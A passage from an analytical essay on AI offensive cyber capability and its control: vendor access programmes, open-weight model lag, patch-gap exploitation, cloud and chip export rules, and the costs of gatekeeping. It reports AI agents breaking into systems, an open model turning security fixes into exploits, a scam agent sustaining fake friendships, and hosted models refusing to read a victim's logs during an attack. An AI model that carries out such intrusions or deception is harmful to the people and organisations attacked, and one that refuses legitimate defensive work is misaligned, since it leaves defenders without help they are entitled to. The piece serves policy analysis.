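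The vendor controls only the model. The attackers that the National Cyber Security Centre described ran their models inside programs such as Artex, which belongs to a class of software designed for authorised testing. OpenAI was running its own models when agents broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal, so there was no customer for a vendor to turn away.

### Models that anyone can download

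Cheap open models, which the National Cyber Security Centre also mentioned, are a bigger problem because they require no account and users can often remove their safeguards. The safety organisation SaferAI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, refused none of the offensive hacking or risky biology tasks it received, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

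Checks by vendors therefore restrict an ability only until an open-weight model acquires it. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, estimated that delay for hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on 70 short tasks. It did less well on simulated company networks, including one where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. There it got about as far as a closed model from seven months earlier. The lag had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI gives the network result less weight because it tested only a few networks, and none had staff or software defending it.

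Two later estimates are similar. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, compared scores and found that GLM-5.3 performed at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that an open-weight model from November performed about as well as a closed one from June, and concluded that the gap was broadly unchanged.

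The gap in general ability looks shorter. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each open-weight model's score on a broad index and found the date when a public closed model first matched it. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, up from 64 when its weights came out on 4 November. The gap will grow by a day each day until a better open-weight model comes out.

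These figures may be closer than they look. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones, which developers cannot prepare for, and found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Adjusting for that would raise Raschka's three months to nearly six. But the post notes that companies hosting open models sometimes run them badly, which would exaggerate the gap in private tests.

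### What the delay buys

At any given moment, an attacker with an open-weight model is weaker than one with the best closed model. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study that measured hacking ability by the length of the tasks a model could complete, in hours of human work. Since 2024 that length had doubled every 5.7 months. If the trend continues, a model that is *L* months behind can handle tasks shorter by a factor of

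2^(*L* / 5.7)

If open models lag by 6.5 months, the middle of Lee and Barry's range, the best closed model can complete attacks 2.2 times as long as the best open model can. When the closed model can complete a three-hour attack, the open one can complete an attack of about 80 minutes. With a lag of three months, the ratio is only 1.4. These figures are rough because they assume smooth progress, and actual progress has been less even.

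The lag also gives defenders time to use the stronger models first. Let *d* be the time they take to discover a flaw that the best closed model can find, *f* the time to write a fix, and *i* the time until users have installed it. They are ready before open-weight models catch up if

*d* + *f* + *i* < *L*

The times in this table are invented, but the differences between the systems are realistic.

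| System | Discover | Fix | Install | Total | Ready within 6.5 months? | Ready within 3 months? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web browser | 2 weeks | 2 weeks | 1 week | 5 weeks | Yes | Yes |
| Company payroll software | 1 month | 2 months | 2 months | 5 months | Yes | No |
| Hospital scanner | 1 month | 4 months | 12 months | 17 months | No | No |

A published security fix reveals the flaw it repairs, so even the browser is less safe than it looks. Firefox's developers work in public, and anyone can read a fix before the update reaches users. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave such fixes to GLM-5.3, which turned them into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. The attacks required only one click from the victim. An attacker who starts from the fix does not have to discover the flaw, so an open model that is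 months behind at finding flaws may still be good enough to exploit them.

The delay also does not prevent abuse that open models can already carry out. The agent that kept up a friendship on WhatsApp for a week ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. On Raschka's index, the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro outscores every public closed model from before September 2026, including those two. A scam syndicate can therefore automate casual conversation with an open model and avoid a vendor's passport check.

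Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, concluded in June that it was no longer possible to keep powerful hacking abilities from malicious people, so restricting Anthropic's Mythos models no longer mattered. This is hard to dispute as a forecast for any one ability, but it isn't enough reason to drop the restrictions. AISI still found a gap of about five months in December, and a company that uses that time can fix a lot of software.

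It is less certain whether companies are using the time. In October 2026, a run of critical flaws in widely used software became known as "Black October". Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that the risks had started to materialise. Lambert's best guess was that patching had also sped up, but that the rise in newly found flaws would take a long time to level off.

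### Checks on renting computers

An operator who downloads a model still needs hardware to run it. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, has about 1.1 trillion parameters, which take up about 1.1 terabytes at one byte each. An Nvidia H200, a chip made for AI, has 0.141 terabytes of memory. Eight of them could barely hold the model, and 16 would leave enough memory to run it. Few people own 16 such chips, so most would have to rent them from a cloud company, which could ask who they were.

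In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers, as banks do. The proposal was still not final when the Biden administration left office a year later. That administration's last major rule on AI chips, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, came with advice for cloud companies whose customers train models on rented machines. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), the advice was that companies should in some cases ask whether the customer means to export the model. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

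Know-your-customer duties have since returned as conditions for selling chips. Since January 2026, exporters seeking permission to send certain chips to China have had to show that they check customers' identities and guard against remote use by others, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The House of Representatives also passed a Remote Access Security Act, aimed at the rental of chips through the cloud, by 369 votes to 22 (Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*), though a bill also needs Senate approval to become law.

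The most important change is a US rule, in effect since 19 November 2026, that is meant to stop companies from getting round limits on chip shipments by renting the same chips in another country. It was issued by BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that controls exports. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already had such customers must get a licence by 17 February 2027 or risk losing future supplies. The bureau is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the rule.

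"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. An H200 counts for about 15,800 units, so the threshold is about 760 H200s. A Chinese company needs far more than that to train a leading model, but a criminal needs only about 16 to run Ergo, which is about 2% of the threshold. The rule also doesn't cover the criminal unless a company from a listed country is behind the rental.

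Even for its intended targets, the rule depends on suppliers finding out who ultimately owns a customer. Quartz (2026) reported on whether Chinese AI companies had obtained restricted chips without licences through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), the bureau responded with guidance on 31 May that the licence requirement depends on where the parent company is headquartered, as it had since 2023. A front company whose owner hides behind a nominee is harder to trace than a subsidiary that appears in its parent's accounts, and a supplier that fails in good faith to identify the owner may lack the knowledge that triggers the rule.

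None of these measures requires cloud companies to identify every customer. A general requirement would cover the operator with 16 rented chips, at least until smaller models could do the same work on a home computer. In August 2025, researchers at Epoch AI found that this took a year or less, according to the group's list of findings, *Open-weight models*.

### The cost of gatekeeping

These checks burden small firms and independent researchers most. An individual can join only the lowest tier of Anthropic's programme, however skilled they are. If Anthropic met its targets, the rail company's testers would wait about two weeks for Red Team approval and another week for permission to serve clients. In autumn 2026 Anthropic was running late. Three weeks is about a tenth of a 6.5-month lead over open-weight models, so slow approval uses up some of the time that the restrictions are meant to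 give defenders.

OpenAI's terms also require a member to cover OpenAI's costs, with no upper limit, if anyone uses the member's access in breach of the rules and a third party suffers. A large bank can insure against this financial risk more easily than a five-person firm. OpenAI has withdrawn Daybreak Blue from some individuals because of a fault in its own verification process, and told them to reapply without guaranteeing approval.

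Approval can also be quick. AppSec Santa describes a refusal from Claude in the morning and approval the same afternoon. Anthropic aims to decide on applications for its lowest tier within two days. That is reasonable for planned work but too slow for a company under attack, as Hugging Face was when hosted models refused to read its logs.

Privacy is a concern even for members who are admitted easily. A tester's conversations with a model may describe unfixed flaws in a client's systems, and the vendor keeps those conversations under the usual terms. Anyone who stole them could learn how to break into the clients' systems. Anthropic exempts some organisations from this retention and plans to let eligible ones store the data in their own cloud accounts, a change that would help large customers first.

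Gatekeeping also gives a few companies power over who can defend themselves. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees a breach of its policies, and OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region. A European grid operator that wanted Anthropic's top tier would need to pass a review that involves a foreign government. Caution is reasonable with tools that could cut off a country's electricity, but the companies' power would be easier to accept if applicants could appeal refusals to an outside body. Neither programme describes such an appeal.

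Security teams that a vendor turns away can run open-weight models on their own machines. AISI lists this among the benefits of such models, along with privacy and the assurance that no supplier can change or withdraw them. Hugging Face's investigators did this in July with GLM-5.2, which would have helped the intruder just as readily.
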